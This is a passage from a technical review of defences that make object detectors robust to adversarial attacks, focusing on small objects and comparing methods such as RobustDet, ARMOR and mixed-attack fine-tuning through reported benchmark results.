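| ATSS | 3.5 → 3.1 | 11.7 → 13.0 | 17.2 → 22.2 | 26.1 → 33.8 |
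| AutoAssign | 4.0 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 17.4 | 12.9 → 20.9 | 15.6 → 26.5 |

These gains suggest that the remedy is not specific to the smallest objects. For every detector, scores rose more for objects above 16 pixels than for smaller ones, both in points and relative to the starting score, and ATSS got slightly worse on the smallest size class. On COCO, the advantage for tiny objects is hard to judge because the supplement reports their gain as 3.7 points in its table and 1.7 in its text.

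*SET* suppresses high-frequency information, based on the observation that removing it can help with tiny objects. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025) do nearly the opposite in *HS-FPN*, using high-pass filters to find and strengthen the features of tiny objects, and also report better results than leading detectors on AI-TOD. The two methods are compatible if the high frequencies that *SET* suppresses are mostly background clutter, since both then make objects stand out more. Liu and Cui argue that the coarsest pyramid maps often receive no positive training examples from tiny objects, and they feed the information in those maps into the finer ones.

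All three methods improve normally trained detectors. But if adversarial training has made the backbone insensitive to the faint detail in a small car, a filter applied afterwards to the feature maps has no signal from that detail to strengthen.

### Separate filters for clean and attacked images

RobustDet, like the 2023 defence for overhead images, targets the conflict between clean and attacked training images. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, looked for this conflict in a detector trained with MTD. They trained it for a few more steps on a batch of attacked images and measured how the loss changed on a separate clean batch, then did the reverse. The loss rose for most images in both tests, and attacked images harmed the learning of clean ones more than clean images harmed the learning of attacked ones. The two kinds of image sometimes produced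 gradients in opposing directions in the first few layers.

Their remedy gives the detector several sets of filters. A small network, the discriminator, estimates from the input what kind of image it is and outputs a weight for each set. The detector then uses the weighted average of the filters:

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,\theta_i$$

Here θ_i is one of M sets of filters and π_i is its weight. A clean image can thus pass through filters that training on attacked images has barely changed.

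RobustDet seemed to avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. On PASCAL VOC, it scored 75.4 AP on clean images, compared with 77.5 for the undefended SSD and 48.0 for MTD. On COCO, its clean score was 36.7, compared with 42.0 for the undefended SSD and 24.2 for MTD.

When Li and colleagues tested the defence they call AARD with smaller attack steps, its AP under an attack on classification fell from the claimed 41.5 to 0.7. It also scored below an undefended SSD under an attack on boxes (3.9 against 5.3) and under an attack on both classes and boxes (1.0 against 1.4). They traced the failure to AARD's discriminator, which detected large perturbations but missed the accumulation of several small ones.

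RobustDet's high clean score therefore does not show that separating clean and adversarial images recovers accuracy without sacrificing robustness, because the detector had almost no robustness. The re-evaluation does not undermine the conflict that Dong and colleagues measured separately in the MTD detector, and that conflict could still explain part of the loss in clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues give no results by object size, however, so their measurement does not show whether the conflict is stronger for small objects.

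### Choosing and mixing the training attacks

In February 2026, Winter and colleagues compared attacks to find which make the best training images. They took detectors already trained on COCO and fine-tuned them on PASCAL VOC photographs altered by one attack or a mixture. OSFD disrupts a detector's internal features, so that it misses objects, misclassifies them or detects objects that aren't there. EBAD mainly changes the predicted classes. Its perturbation budget here was 50, large enough to distort the image visibly. The table gives mean AP for YOLOv3 at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

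| Fine-tuned on | Clean | OSFD | EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD images | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EBAD images | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

Training on OSFD images lowered the score on clean images by only 2.3 points, and training on the mixture lowered it by 2.8 points while protecting against both attacks. Adding clean images to the training set reduced robustness much more than it improved clean accuracy. When the training images were altered with another attack, CAA, cutting their share from 100% to 25% recovered about two points of clean AP but lowered the score under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0.

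The loss on clean images is much smaller than the roughly 20 points that adversarially trained detectors lost on PASCAL VOC in Li and colleagues' tests, but the two experiments measure different kinds of robustness. Winter and colleagues generated their attacked images once, in advance, whereas ordinary adversarial training recomputes them as the detector changes. A detector can learn to handle a fixed set of altered images and still be vulnerable to a new attack computed on its updated weights.

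Two of the fine-tuned detectors scored higher on altered images than on clean ones, which suggests that they adapted to the look of their training sets, much as a detector trained on fog adapts to fog. The detector fine-tuned on OSFD images scored 73.9 under a weaker version of CAA, slightly higher than its score on clean images. The one fine-tuned on EBAD scored 70.0 under a weaker EBAD attack and 68.7 on clean images.

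Winter and colleagues also scored the detectors with all classes merged into one, which ignores labeling errors. After training on OSFD images, this score fell from 80.0 to 77.7 on clean photographs, as large a drop as in mean AP. Most of the small loss on clean photographs therefore seems to come from missed objects, false alarms or badly placed boxes rather than confused classes. The benchmark gives no scores by object size, so it is unknown whether small objects account for the loss. It also uses only everyday photographs.

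### Random patches and masked backgrounds

*ARMOR*, published in August 2026, replaces adversarial training. Wang and colleagues wanted to protect a car detector against printed patches on car roofs, but had fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the site. They report that adversarial fine-tuning was highly unstable on so little data and gave bad results, but they don't provide its scores for comparison.

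Their method has three phases:

1. Fine-tune the detector on ordinary images from the site.
2. Continue with images in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black and a patch of random pixels covers the middle of each car.
3. Add the original images back to the training set, so that the detector does not learn to report every region that isn't black.

The main test used 63 frames from a fixed camera above a side street. The confidence below is the detector's average score for the real cars, from 0 to 1. The attacker optimised the patch against the defended detector itself. Every version also trained with simulated weather.

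| Training | Confidence, clean | Confidence, attacked | AP, clean | AP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.14 | 100 | 95 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.25 | 100 | 92 |
| With random patches and masked backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.59 | 64 | 30 |
| All three phases | 0.92 | 0.62 | 100 | 97 |

Masking the background contributed most of the gain in confidence, which supports the idea that a detector's use of an object's surroundings makes it vulnerable to attack. Clean confidence fell only slightly. Under attack, the ordinary detector still had an AP of 95, because it gave the patched cars low scores but ranked them above nearly everything else. It would miss most of them at the usual threshold of 0.5, but a much lower threshold could recover many. *ARMOR* mainly preserved confidence, so its gain would almost vanish in the AP figures used for COCO or DIOR.

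The method may also work poorly on small cars. A detector relies more on the surroundings when a car has little visible detail, and masked training discourages it from using them. With motion blur and no patch, average confidence was 0.95 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.65 with *ARMOR*. Blur only roughly approximates small size, but it removes the same kind of detail. The cars in these tests were large enough for a patch on the roof to be visible, and Wang and colleagues do not break down their main results or their ablation by size. Success against patches also does not imply protection against small changes to every pixel.

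### Budgets and losses scaled to object size

If a uniform budget is too severe for small objects, engineers could train with a smaller one inside those objects' bounding boxes. The Gaussian model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The table is again for the 10×10 object, with the test attack fixed at 4 grey levels per pixel whatever the training budget.

| Training budget | Clean error | Error under an attack of 4 |
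|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 22.7% |

Lowering the training budget from 4 to 3 removes two thirds of the clean loss and adds only 0.6 points to the error under attack. The step from 3 to 4 adds so much clean loss because the rule then drops all the weaker pixels at once. Real cars have a range of contrasts, so the improvement would probably be less striking. The general pattern should still be similar, because a slightly smaller budget brings back pixels that an attack can almost cancel, and giving them a small weight adds little risk.

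Scaling the loss by object size, instead of the budget, tests whether small objects lose accuracy because the weight updates neglect them. *Tiny Focal Loss* (2026) does this for ordinary training, where gradients from larger objects otherwise dominate. If the same neglect is the cause in adversarial training, the same weighting should raise clean accuracy on small objects. If the cause is the demand for robustness itself, extra weight on attacked small objects would push the detector harder towards ignoring their faint detail, and their clean accuracy could fall further. Putting the extra weight on clean copies of the small objects would avoid that, but would probably make their detection less robust.
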